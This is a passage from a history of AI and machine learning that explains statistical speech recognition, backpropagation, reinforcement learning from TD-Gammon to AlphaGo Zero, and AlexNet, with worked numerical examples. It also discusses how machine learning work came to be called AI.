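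- s-sound, s-sound, vowel: 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.9) × (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.156
- s-sound, vowel, vowel: 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.058

The probability of this recording given "so" is the sum, 0.213 (before rounding). The word "oh" has only the vowel, so its probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. On sound alone, "so" wins easily. But people often read out a zero as "oh", and the preceding words can change the result:

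| Word | Fit to the sound | Chance after "five five" | Product | Chance after "I think" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.213 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.0107 |
| oh | 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.0032 | 0.001 | 0.00003 |

The program would write "oh" in the telephone number and "so" after "I think", even though it has no rule about telephone numbers. In a real system, training sets all these probabilities. The computer adjusts the sound model until the model assigns the highest possible probability to recorded speech whose words are known.

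Text for the word counts was scarce before the web. IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that it had digitised while defending itself against antitrust actions. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. In the late 1980s IBM extended the approach to translation. To translate from French, the program looked for the English sentence that maximised P(English) × P(French given English), so it could learn what good English looks like from English text alone. By about 1992 statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on parsing sentences.

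Whether this work counted as AI depended on who funded it. ARPA had classified its speech recognition programme of the 1970s as AI, but nobody at IBM thought of Jelinek's work that way. Haigh takes this as evidence that AI is an unstable category. The likely reason for IBM's view is that Jelinek's group had given up what AI researchers then considered essential, which was representing what people know about language. Fear of a discredited label can't be the reason, because the group was at work before and during the boom of the 1980s, when the label attracted money.

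### Backpropagation

The perceptron's rule could not train more than one layer because it needs a correct answer for each unit, and the training data contain none for hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. In 1986 Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in Nature on backpropagation, which derives an error signal for each hidden unit from the error at the output. Hinton told Mitchell that several groups had invented backpropagation earlier, and that the three researchers' contribution was to show that it could learn useful representations.

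The method needs units whose output changes smoothly. With a sharp threshold, a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so there is no way to tell whether raising or lowering the weight would help. Researchers therefore replaced the threshold with an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the weighted sum of a unit's inputs.

A small network has one input, two hidden units called A and B, and one output. The input is 1. The weights from the input to A and B are both 0, so each hidden unit outputs 0.5, the midpoint of its curve. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, with a weight of 2 on A and −1 on B, so it is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The correct output is 1.

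1. The error at the output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
2. To get a hidden unit's error signal, multiply this error by the weight that connects the unit to the output, and by the slope of the unit's curve, which is 0.25 here. For A the signal is 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.25. For B it is 0.5 × (−1) × 0.25 = −0.125. A should go up, and B should go down because it pulls the output down.
3. Change each weight by the error signal where the connection ends, times the value where it begins, times a step size, here 0.4. The weights from A and B to the output become 2.1 and −0.9. The weights from the input to A and B become 0.1 and −0.05.

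If the network processes the same input again, its output is 0.66, which is closer to 1. With more layers, step 2 repeats from each layer to the one before it. Over many examples, the hidden units come to respond to features that nobody specified. But the procedure lacks the perceptron's guarantee and can settle on weights that are not the best.

Hinton's favourite demonstration used family trees. The network received a person and a relationship and predicted the related person. It learned from 104 examples, and Hinton kept eight for testing. He compares this task to the way large language models predict the next word. At Carnegie Mellon, the doctoral student Dean Pomerleau used recordings of a human driver to train a network to steer a vehicle from camera images. The network eventually needed about five minutes of driving to learn a road, and it later steered most of the way from Pittsburgh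 to Erie, about a hundred miles.

The first prominent commercial success was reading handwritten numbers. From the mid-1980s Bell Labs worked with images from the US Postal Service, which wanted to automate ZIP code reading. Yann LeCun, who had begun experimenting with convolutional networks as a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, helped create the system. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so once it has learned to detect a stroke in one corner, it can detect that stroke anywhere in the image. In 1996 the company NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines.

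Neural networks did not yet have a decisive lead. *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, reproduces LeCun's 1999 list of results on 10,000 handwritten test digits. A simple linear classifier got 12% wrong, and an ordinary network with 300 hidden units got 4.7% wrong. The convolutional network LeNet-5 got 0.95% wrong, and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between categories, got 1.1% wrong. The difference between those two is 15 digits and could well be due to chance. Support vector machines also came with a mathematical theory about when they would work on new data, so preferring them in 2000 was consistent with the evidence.

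Students in AI courses encountered neural networks again in the 1990s. When Haigh profiled Manchester University's AI group as a student there in 1994, two of its seven members worked on neural networks, and the professor counted the networks as AI's most recent success. A colleague devoted to formal logic maintained that "AI" should stand for "automated inference". But much of the new work on neural networks came from outside the old centres of AI. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and LeCun had trained partly in engineering. Hinton, who had a background in both psychology and AI, built his group in Toronto.

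### Russell and Norvig's rational agents

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) gave AI a definition wide enough for all this work. It begins by sorting existing definitions according to whether they concern thought or behaviour, and whether they measure success against people or against an ideal of rationality:

| | Measured against people | Measured against rationality |
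|---|---|---|
| Thought | Systems that think like humans | Systems that think rationally |
| Behaviour | Systems that act like humans | Systems that act rationally |

Russell and Norvig sort definitions of AI into four groups: thinking like humans, thinking rationally, acting like humans, and acting rationally. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, which imitated the steps of human problem solving, belongs to the first group. Programs that derive conclusions by logic belong to the second, and Turing's test to the third. Russell and Norvig chose the fourth, defining AI as the study of rational agents. An agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, and it is rational if it chooses the action with the best expected result, given what it has perceived and what it knows.

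The word "expected" refers to an average weighted by probability. Suppose a doctor at the clinic in the earlier example is deciding whether to order a biopsy after an abnormal X-ray. A biopsy counts as a loss of 1, in money and discomfort, and missing a cancer counts as a loss of 10. Without a biopsy, the expected loss is 10 times the probability of cancer, or 5 for a smoker and 0.83 for a non-smoker, so the rational choice is to order the biopsy only for the smoker. The doctor can't make this decision by logic alone, because the X-ray doesn't prove that the patient has cancer or that the patient doesn't. An agent that has to act before it is certain needs probabilities and a measure of how much each outcome matters.

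The definition doesn't specify how an agent chooses what to do. It could use rules, search, a Bayesian network, a trained neural network, or methods from economics and operations research that AI textbooks had left out. One of the book's 27 chapters was about neural networks. The definition also excludes very little. Russell and Norvig counted a thermostat as an agent, in the lowest of four classes that range from simple reflex agents to agents that weigh how desirable each outcome is. Schank's imagined program, which matched 31 sentences with 31 stored responses, would also qualify if users typed only those sentences. But the book became the standard undergraduate text around the world, so a generation of students learned a version of AI that allowed for statistical methods.

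### Machine learning adopts the test set

Machine learning changed even more than AI did. Thomas Dietterich, who attended the 1980 workshop as a student, told Mitchell that researchers then believed each learning problem had a right answer, usually a particular logical expression. His programs often found a different expression that fitted the training data equally well, and he concluded that they had missed the answer. Researchers had not yet settled on the idea of keeping separate data for testing. Langley (1986), the editor of the journal Machine Learning, wrote in *On Machine Learning* in its first issue that the field shared AI's "bias towards symbolic representations rather than numeric ones" and was much closer to AI than to pattern recognition.

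Leslie Valiant had already proposed another way to think about learning in 1984. In his framework, training examples come at random from some source, and the learner has to do well on new examples from the same source. It doesn't have to find the one true rule. This made it possible to calculate how many examples are enough. In a standard version of the result, if a program picks any rule that fits all its training examples from a list of N candidates, it needs at most

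(1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

examples to keep its error rate on new cases below ε, except with probability δ. With a million candidate rules, a 5% error rate and a 1% risk of failure, that comes to 369 examples. The formula also shows why a program with more candidate rules to choose from needs more data.

Funders had a more practical reason to want tests. In the mid-1980s many agencies hesitated to pay for AI because researchers had promised too much. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed to judge speech recognition projects by their scores on shared data. One result was TIMIT, a set of recordings first issued in 1988, in which 630 speakers read ten sentences each. It came divided into training and test data. The researcher Kenneth Church, quoted in *Datasets*, called Wayne's approach "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and recalled that people who had objected to two tests a year were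 soon testing themselves every hour.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that DARPA's policy encouraged the shift from symbolic AI to machine learning. This is plausible because symbolic AI's main attractions were its readable rules and its resemblance to human thought, and test scores measure neither. But the policy can't have started the shift, because IBM's system was working before the policy existed.

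In machine learning, the habit spread through a collection of datasets that David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put online in 1987. Langley (2011) recalled in *The changing science of machine learning* that researchers adopted it quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones on the same tasks. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), machine learning began to look more like pattern recognition again. The main AI conference had turned that subject away in 1971.

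Langley had come to regret part of this change by the time he addressed the American AI conference in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems* (Langley, 1997). He said that researchers publishing in the journal had mostly studied logical rules and decision trees in 1986, but by 1996 accepted any method that improved with experience, including neural networks and probabilistic methods. The problems they studied, however, had become narrower. Most work now dealt with sorting cases into categories or learning simple reactions from rewards, and had little connection to AI's original goal of a complete agent that perceives, plans, acts and communicates. Langley blamed the convenience of the Irvine datasets and companies' interest in data mining, among other things.

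He conceded that research on learning for language and vision was growing, but said that the people doing it did not call themselves machine learning researchers. He was probably right that shared tests led people to work on problems with one correct answer per case. Planners and conversations are harder to test that way. But this narrower focus also made progress measurable, and many of the narrow methods turned out to be useful in larger systems.

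### Two cultures of statistics

Mitchell finds it remarkable that machine learning researchers paid almost no attention to statistics for most of the 1980s. Most statisticians also paid little attention to machine learning. Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, explained this in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) by describing two cultures. In the data modelling culture, a statistician assumes that the data come from a certain kind of formula with some random noise, estimates the numbers in the formula, and interprets them. In the algorithmic culture, an analyst treats the process that produced the data as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts well. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture.

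Either kind of modeller could use the loan formula in the first section. A data modeller would test whether the weight on missed payments differs from zero by more than chance would explain, and would interpret that weight as a fact about borrowers. An algorithmic modeller would check how many new applicants the formula classifies correctly, and would replace it with a decision tree if the tree did better.

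Breiman had changed his mind while working as a consultant. In one project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to use a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the fragments it breaks into, to tell whether it contained chlorine. The spectra varied in length, which made standard statistical formulas hard to apply. Breiman set aside 5,000 of the 30,000 compounds for testing, built a decision tree from 1,500 possible yes-or-no questions, and got 95% accuracy. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

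Breiman and three colleagues published a book on decision trees in 1984, independently of Quinlan's ID3. Quinlan's work on chess endings was considered AI, while Breiman's use of the same technique on chemicals was considered statistics. The two groups later converged on ensembles, in which many trees vote on each case. Michael Jordan, who worked in both fields, told Mitchell that machine learning and statistics are two sides of the same coin, with machine learning focused more on building systems and statistics more on making sure that answers are trustworthy.

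Breiman objected that the conclusions of data modelling are about the model and not about nature. In one study he described, a formula for professors' salaries had a statistically significant gender coefficient, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination although nobody had shown that the formula fitted the data. He was right that researchers should check such formulas against new data, but good predictions would not have settled the question of discrimination either. A formula could predict salaries well from job titles and still leave open whether women had a fair chance of promotion. Statisticians who wanted to explain data therefore had reason to care about more than accuracy. After his work on Bayesian networks, Pearl spent years developing mathematics for questions about cause and effect.

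Researchers in other fields have since moved in Breiman's direction. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole since 2015, while logistic and linear regression have stagnated or fallen behind.

### Avoiding the name

Companies dropped the AI label quickly after the expert system business collapsed. During the 1990s they sold much the same rule-based software as "business logic". According to A History of AI, Usama Fayyad remembered companies refusing to hire AI specialists when he was completing his AI doctorate in 1991. Universities changed more slowly. Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared, but grants became harder to get, and combined attendance at AI conferences fell from its peak in 1986 until about 1999.

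Neural network researchers had their own conference from 1987, now called NeurIPS. By the 2010s it was much larger than the meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American AI society. Haigh gives two reasons why these researchers stayed away from AI: the name still carried a stigma, and symbolic AI was so dominant in the AI societies that they felt more comfortable elsewhere. The second reason would have applied even if AI had not gone through a bust. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee and found that few were interested.

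Citation counts can overstate how important neural networks were during these years. Cardon and colleagues compared publications on neural networks with publications on symbolic AI and concluded that neural networks became dominant again in the mid-1990s, but they left out newer probabilistic methods. Mitchell says these methods had displaced neural networks, which were very scarce in machine learning by 2012. Neural networks could therefore overtake symbolic AI in the comparison while most people in machine learning were working on something else. Cardon and colleagues also measured influence by citations collected in 2018, when deep learning researchers were heavily citing the neural network papers of the 1990s.

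Not everyone avoided the AI label. Pearl received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2011 for work that he and others called AI. In the same year IBM's Watson beat human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* by searching millions of documents for phrases statistically similar to the clues. IBM promoted Watson as artificial intelligence, although its speech researchers had not considered their own statistical methods AI.

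## Reinforcement learning between planning and statistics, 1988 to 2017

Watson found its answers by statistics, but it chose its bets with a strategy that Gerald Tesauro and colleagues at IBM had trained on simulated games of *Jeopardy!* using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. This method fits neither side of the division that Allen Newell described. Like pattern recognition, it learns and works with continuous quantities, but its task is to find actions that lead to a goal, which was also the task of the General Problem Solver and STRIPS.

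Reinforcement learning differs from most machine learning in the feedback it uses. In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the correct answer for each example. A reinforcement learning program finds out only how well its own action turned out, not whether another would have been better, so it has to try actions that look worse in case they are better. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), notes that Frank Rosenblatt and Bernard Widrow wrote about reward and punishment, although their machines learned from correct answers.

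### States, rewards and values

A state is the situation a program is in, such as a position on a board. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. A policy is the program's rule for choosing actions. The value of a state is the total reward the program can expect from there on. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later.

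Reward and value can differ a lot. In chess, the usual reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Capturing a queen earns no reward, but it usually leads to a state with a higher value. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding captures directly, because the program might learn to take pieces even when that loses the game.

In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman, who was studying how to control systems over time, worked out how the values of different states depend on one another. If the program always acts in the best way, then

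v(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) × [r + γ v(s′)]

For each action a, one adds the reward r to the discounted value of the next state s′ in every possible outcome, then averages these sums, weighted by their probabilities p. The value of s is the highest of these averages.

The five-town map from the A\* example shows how this works. Let the reward for each road be minus its length in miles, with no discounting. Goal has a value of 0, so South is worth −90, North −55 and West −150. From Start, the three options are worth:

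- through South: −65 − 90 = −155
- through North: −85 − 55 = −140
- through West: −35 − 150 = −185

Start is therefore worth −140, and the best route goes through North, as A\* found. In A\*, h estimates the same quantity with the sign reversed, so Sutton and Barto treat heuristic search as a way to solve Bellman's equation approximately.

The equation also works when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a flood lengthens the road from North to Goal to 135 miles on one trip in four. North is then worth 0.75 × (−55) + 0.25 × (−135) = −75. The route through North averages 160 miles, so the driver should go through South.

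### Planning with a model, learning without one

A driver with a map and flood statistics can calculate these values before leaving home. This is planning, and it requires a model, which is anything that predicts the next state and reward. A driver without a map can still estimate the values by making many trips and recording how long they were.

Donald Michie, whose chess problem later led to ID3, built a learner of the second kind out of matchboxes. Each box stood for a position in noughts and crosses and held beads whose colours stood for moves. Michie drew a bead at random to choose each move. After each game, he added beads to the boxes he had used or removed beads from them, depending on the result.

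Even with a perfect model, a planner often cannot compute exact values and needs estimates, which it can learn. The rules of backgammon are fully known, but the game has about 10^20 states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving Bellman's equation for it would take the fastest computers thousands of years.

Sutton and Barto's program Dyna-Q both plans and learns. In one experiment it had to find its way through a maze of 47 squares. It learned from every real step, recorded where each move had led, and then practised on imaginary steps taken from that record. Without imaginary steps it needed about 25 trips to find a route close to the shortest. With five imaginary steps for every real one it needed about five trips, and with 50 it needed three. The program used the same formula to learn from real and imaginary steps, which supports Sutton and Barto's view that people have exaggerated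 the contrast between planning and learning.

Planning could also discourage exploration. When the experimenters opened a shortcut in another maze, Dyna-Q never found it. Its record showed no way through at that point, and more planning made it less likely to check.

### Temporal-difference learning

The simplest way to learn values is to wait for the final result and adjust every earlier estimate towards it. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, proposed adjusting each estimate towards the next one instead. If a forecaster says on Monday that the chance of rain on Saturday is 50%, and on Tuesday that it is 75%, the forecaster can conclude without waiting for Saturday that Monday's estimate was probably too low. Samuel had used this idea in his checkers program, but nobody had studied it separately or shown when it works.

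In its basic form, the update after each step is

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate for the state the program has just left, V(s′) is the estimate for the state it has reached, and α sets the size of the correction.

Suppose a token starts in the middle of a row of five squares and moves left or right at random. The reward is 1 if the token leaves the row on the right and 0 if it leaves on the left. With no discounting, the value of a square is the chance of leaving on the right, which is 5/6 for square 5 and 4/6 for square 4. All the estimates start at 0.5, and α is 0.1.

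1. The token moves from square 5 off the right-hand end. The reward is 1 and there is no next square, so V(5) becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 + 0 − 0.5) = 0.55.
2. On the next walk it moves from square 4 to square 5. The reward is 0, but square 5 is now worth 0.55, so V(4) becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.55 − 0.5) = 0.505.

The estimate for square 4 rises before the second walk ends, and it would have risen even if that walk had ended on the left. Over many walks, the estimates move close to the true values.

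Sutton tested the idea on 100 sets of ten such walks and compared it with the rule Widrow's group had used for single-layer networks, which adjusts every prediction towards the final outcome. All the versions that gave more weight to recent predictions had smaller errors than Widrow's rule. This is surprising because, with enough repetition, Widrow's rule fits the training walks as closely as possible.

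Sutton explained the result with an imaginary game. A player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from it to one that loses nine times out of ten, and then wins by luck. Someone who learns only from the outcomes of games will remember the unfamiliar position as good. The temporal-difference method rates it as bad, which is probably right. Sutton conceded that the method can mislead if the bad position always wins when the player reaches it through the unfamiliar one. In that case, the outcome is the better guide. The method depends on each state's description including everything that affects what happens next.

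### TD-Gammon

The method's first big success was Tesauro's backgammon program. Deep search is impractical in backgammon because each turn has 21 possible rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each. As Tesauro (1995) explained in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, his program relied mainly on a neural network that estimated each side's chances. The program listed the legal moves, used the network to score the position after each, and chose the best. To train the network, the program played both sides and, after every turn, used the difference between successive estimates to adjust the network's weights. The weights were random at first, and early games could last for thousands of moves.

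In the first experiments, the network received only the number of pieces at each point on the board. After 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from experts' games and won a computer championship in 1989. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made inputs, which described features that experts consider important. The result, TD-Gammon 1.0, was better than any previous program. It lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

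Forty games with dice are too few to show that the two were equally good. But leading players changed their opening moves after studying the program's analysis, which is hard to explain unless the program was very strong. The later versions had both more training and a short search, so their results are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best backgammon players, told Tesauro that chess computers were dumb machines that calculated quickly, whereas Tesauro's backgammon program was "a smart machine which learns from experience". Most AI researchers in the 1970s would have more readily recognised the chess computers as AI.

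Tesauro doubted that the method would work as easily in other games. The dice forced the program to explore a wide variety of positions, while a program that plays itself at chess or Go might keep repeating a few bad lines. Good play in those games also depends more on how the pieces relate to one another. He was right to expect difficulties with Go, where the best programs were still at amateur level twenty years later.

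### The Atari network

In 2015 DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, published a paper in Nature about a network that learned to play Atari video games. It used Q-learning, which Chris Watkins had introduced in 1989. The program estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

This is the temporal-difference update, with the value of the next state taken to be the Q of its best action, a′. Once the estimates are good, the program can choose the action with the highest Q without predicting where that action leads, so it needs no model.

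DeepMind's convolutional network received the last four screens, the score and the possible joystick actions, but not the rules. The researchers used the same design for 49 games and trained a separate copy on each, for the equivalent of about 38 days of play. Because successive screens are nearly identical, the researchers stored past moves and trained the network on random samples of them.

The network achieved more than 75% of a professional games tester's score in 29 of the 49 games. In *Breakout* it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and bounce the ball behind it. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it did no better than random play, because the player has to get past several dangers to reach a key before scoring any points. STRIPS could have found the actions needed to reach the key if someone had described the room in logic, but it could not have learned anything from the screen.

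### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go programs combined learning with search. For AlphaGo, the researchers trained a network on 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It predicted the next move correctly 57% of the time, and they then improved it by having it play earlier versions of itself. A second network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions in self-play games.

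AlphaGo used both networks in Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time. At each position it follows the move with the highest total of

average result so far + P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the first network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all the moves in that position. The programs multiply the second term by a constant, which is 1 in this example. Suppose only two moves are plausible. The first has an average result of 0.5 after 85 tries, with P = 0.7, and the second has an average of 0.4 after 15 tries, with P = 0.3. The totals are 0.58 and 0.59, so the search tries the second move next, although the first has done better so far. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo combined the second network's prediction with the result of a quick simulated game, and used the combined value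 to update the averages for the moves that led there. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) received the rules of Go but no human games. A single network suggested moves and predicted the winner. The program played itself, trying 1,600 lines of play before each move. Search usually found better moves than the network suggested on its own, so the researchers trained the network to imitate the search's choices as well as to predict who would win. The improved network then made later searches stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

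DeepMind later trained a larger network for 40 days and measured its Elo rating with and without search. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should win about three games in four.

| Program | Search during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which won 60 online games against professionals | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee | yes | 3,739 |
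| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | no | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. Without search, its network was still almost as strong as the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, which had used search on far more hardware.

AlphaGo Zero's rating cannot be split into 3,055 points from learning and the rest from search. The network had learned by imitating search, so even its strength without search during play owed a lot to search. The search also depended on the network, since earlier programs that used Monte Carlo tree search without one had remained at amateur level. AlphaGo Zero fits Newell and Simon's account of intelligence as heuristic search better than most programs of the 1990s do, although its heuristic was learned rather than written by a person.

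### Sutton's bitter lesson

Two years later, Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computing power had ultimately beaten all others "by a large margin". Most researchers work as if the available computing power were fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and the general methods catch up over a period somewhat longer than a typical project. In notes on the essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen identifies search and learning in particular as the methods that benefit.

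One of Sutton's examples is Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Sutton therefore divides the field differently than Newell did. He groups Deep Blue's search with neural networks and separates both from expert systems.

The Go programs support Sutton's argument, because AlphaGo Zero played better than the versions that had started from human games. TD-Gammon's hand-made inputs improved its play, but Sutton's argument allows for that in the short run. The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a harder objection within days, arguing in *A Better Lesson* that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. A convolutional network can recognise an object anywhere in an image because a person designed it to. AlphaGo Zero also used convolutional layers, and its search relied on rules that programmers had supplied.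 Brooks is right that these programs still contain human knowledge, but they have mostly dispensed with human knowledge about how to play well, which was Sutton's main target.

In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist DeLong (2025) limits the lesson to problems that are suited, or nearly suited, to search and learning. This restriction is sensible because AlphaGo Zero could easily play millions of games, each with a clear winner, and few problems outside games are like that. But it helps only if people can tell in advance which problems are suitable. Sutton's own claim is also hard to test, because "ultimately" sets no deadline. If built-in knowledge works better today, he can reply that there hasn't been enough computing power yet.

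### The Turing Award

In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery gave Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton the 2024 Turing Award. Its announcement, ACM (2025), calls reinforcement learning a "cornerstone AI technology", credits the two with designs that combine learning and planning, and mentions the method's use in training ChatGPT. The announcement defines AI as the construction of agents that perceive and act, much as Russell and Norvig had done. Reinforcement learning is close to the centre of the field under that definition.

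By 2025 the AI label attracted money and attention, so the announcement is weak evidence of how people classified Barto and Sutton's work when they began it. Their textbook, which is better evidence, places most of the field's growth up to 1989 in machine learning and describes machine learning as a subfield of AI. It also counts Bellman's methods as reinforcement learning because they solve the same equation. Sutton and Barto admit that this "feels a little unnatural", since almost all of those methods require complete knowledge of the system and learn nothing.

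## Why machine learning came to be called AI, 2012 to 2022

In 2011 most machine learning researchers still avoided the name "artificial intelligence". Ten years later companies, journalists and many of the researchers were using it for the same kind of work. Neural networks had suddenly become much better at recognising images during that time, but people disagree about how much this explains the change of name.

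### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of about 15 million photographs in some 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues collected the photographs from the web and paid people through an online service to label them. From 2010 researchers could enter a yearly contest that used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million photographs for training. Each program listed five categories for each test photograph, and the answer counted as an error if the correct category was not among them.

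The winner in 2012 was a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, now called AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes its eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers. The first layer had 96 small filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels. The filters started with random values, but after training some responded to edges at particular angles and others to patches of colour, although nobody had programmed them to.

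Much of AlexNet's design was meant to speed up training. The S-shaped curve in the earlier backpropagation example flattens at both ends. At a weighted sum of 5, its slope is below 0.01, so the error signal almost vanishes and the weights hardly change. AlexNet's units output the weighted sum if it was positive and 0 otherwise, which gives a slope of 1 for every positive sum. In a smaller test, a network with such units learned six times faster than one with S-shaped curves. AlexNet was also too big for the memory of one graphics card, a processor made for video games that does many calculations at once. The team split the network across two cards and trained it for five to six days.

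A network with 60 million adjustable numbers can memorise its training photographs instead of learning anything general from them. To make memorising harder, the team trained it on random 224-pixel squares cut from each 256-pixel photograph, and on their mirror images, which multiplied the number of possible training pictures by 2,048. They also used a method they called dropout in two of the layers, switching off each unit at random half the time so that no unit could rely on particular others.

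| Entry in the 2012 contest | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | 16.4% |
| Average of seven, two of which had also trained on the full ImageNet collection | 15.3% |
| Second-best team | 26.2% |

Some of the winning margin therefore came from averaging and from extra photographs. But the second-best team had also averaged the outputs of several programs, and a single network trained only on the contest's photographs would still have beaten that team by eight percentage points.

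Most vision researchers then believed that people had to design a vision system by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design such a system. AlexNet won people over by cutting the error rate by more than a third on a test that vision researchers had chosen themselves. The objection still applied, since nobody could say in detail how AlexNet recognised a leopard.

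One vision researcher described to Cardon and colleagues the October 2012 meeting where the team presented the result. Li asked LeCun, who was in the audience, whether these models were really so different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun replied that they were "exactly the same and we won all the competitions with them". The dialogue may not be exact, since the researcher's error rates do not match the published ones. LeCun's answer also leaves out the new units and dropout, but he was right that the main change was scale. His early work on ZIP codes had used only 9,298 images of digits.

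Vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two, and by 2015 the error rate had fallen by a further factor of three. Research in speech, translation and text went through similar changes, some of them before 2012. Yet Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote about machine learning and object recognition, and did not call the network AI in either the AlexNet paper or its 2017 prologue.

### The name returns

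By 2016, people saw neural networks as a kind of AI and no longer as a rival to it. Work (2016) noted this change in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, a dissertation based on interviews with 12 researchers.

Businesses took up the term at about the same time. In a report from around 2017, the consultancy Sogeti recalled that two years earlier nobody had used it easily, because the technology "had promised far too much for far too long". On 30 December 2016 Fortune ran a column by Lashinsky (2016), *2017 Will Be the Year of AI*. A year later the public relations agency SHIFT wrote in *The Year AI Features Dominated the Media* that clients increasingly wanted to use the term for their products and plans, whether or not they were really doing AI.

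The largest technology companies had started using the name "AI" earlier. Katz (2017), in *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, lists eleven academics whom Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Uber and Twitter hired to run AI laboratories. Together they had about 320 papers at the NeurIPS conference, counting joint papers more than once. So companies were giving the name "AI" to laboratories run by people who had made their careers in machine learning. But Katz chose which academics to list, and the list covers new laboratories more than existing ones that were renamed. It also doesn't show how many companies kept calling the same work machine learning or data science.

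Some researchers noticed the change in their own writing. In *Artificial Intelligence in Music and Performance*, Caramiaux and Donnarumma (2020) describe two stage works they made together. In the first, which they began in 2014, a program learned to turn signals from a performer's muscles into sound, and they called it machine learning. In the second, from 2019, an algorithm controlled the music and lights while it tried to learn a meaningless sequence of ten digits. They called this one AI because the program's behaviour was the point of the piece and "machine learning" felt too narrow. They still prefer "machine learning" for the algorithms in their research.

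### Counting papers and words

Several people have tried to measure what happened, but most of their counts are of something other than the change of name.

In February 2018, Cardon and colleagues searched the Web of Science, an index of academic publications, for terms such as "perceptron", "deep learning" and "artificial neural network", and found 106,278 publications that they classed as connectionist. A search for terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover", "minimax" and "Lisp" found 65,522 that they classed as symbolic. They then compared how many cited publications each group had over time, adjusting for the size of the index. By this measure, neural networks regained the lead in the mid-1990s, after some three decades behind symbolic methods.

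Their chart stops in 2005, seven years before AlexNet. Extending it would not help much, because neither search depends on whether a paper uses the name "AI". An engineer who predicted floods with a neural network would count as connectionist even if the paper never mentioned AI. The symbolic search also misses planning papers that don't mention logic or another term on the list.

A third search, for "artificial intelligence", found 27,656 publications. The 100 authors these papers cited most fell into two clusters, one around LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton and the other around John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. Papers that used the name by 2018 therefore drew on both traditions. But the search pooled papers from all years, so it does not show when neural networks came to be called AI.

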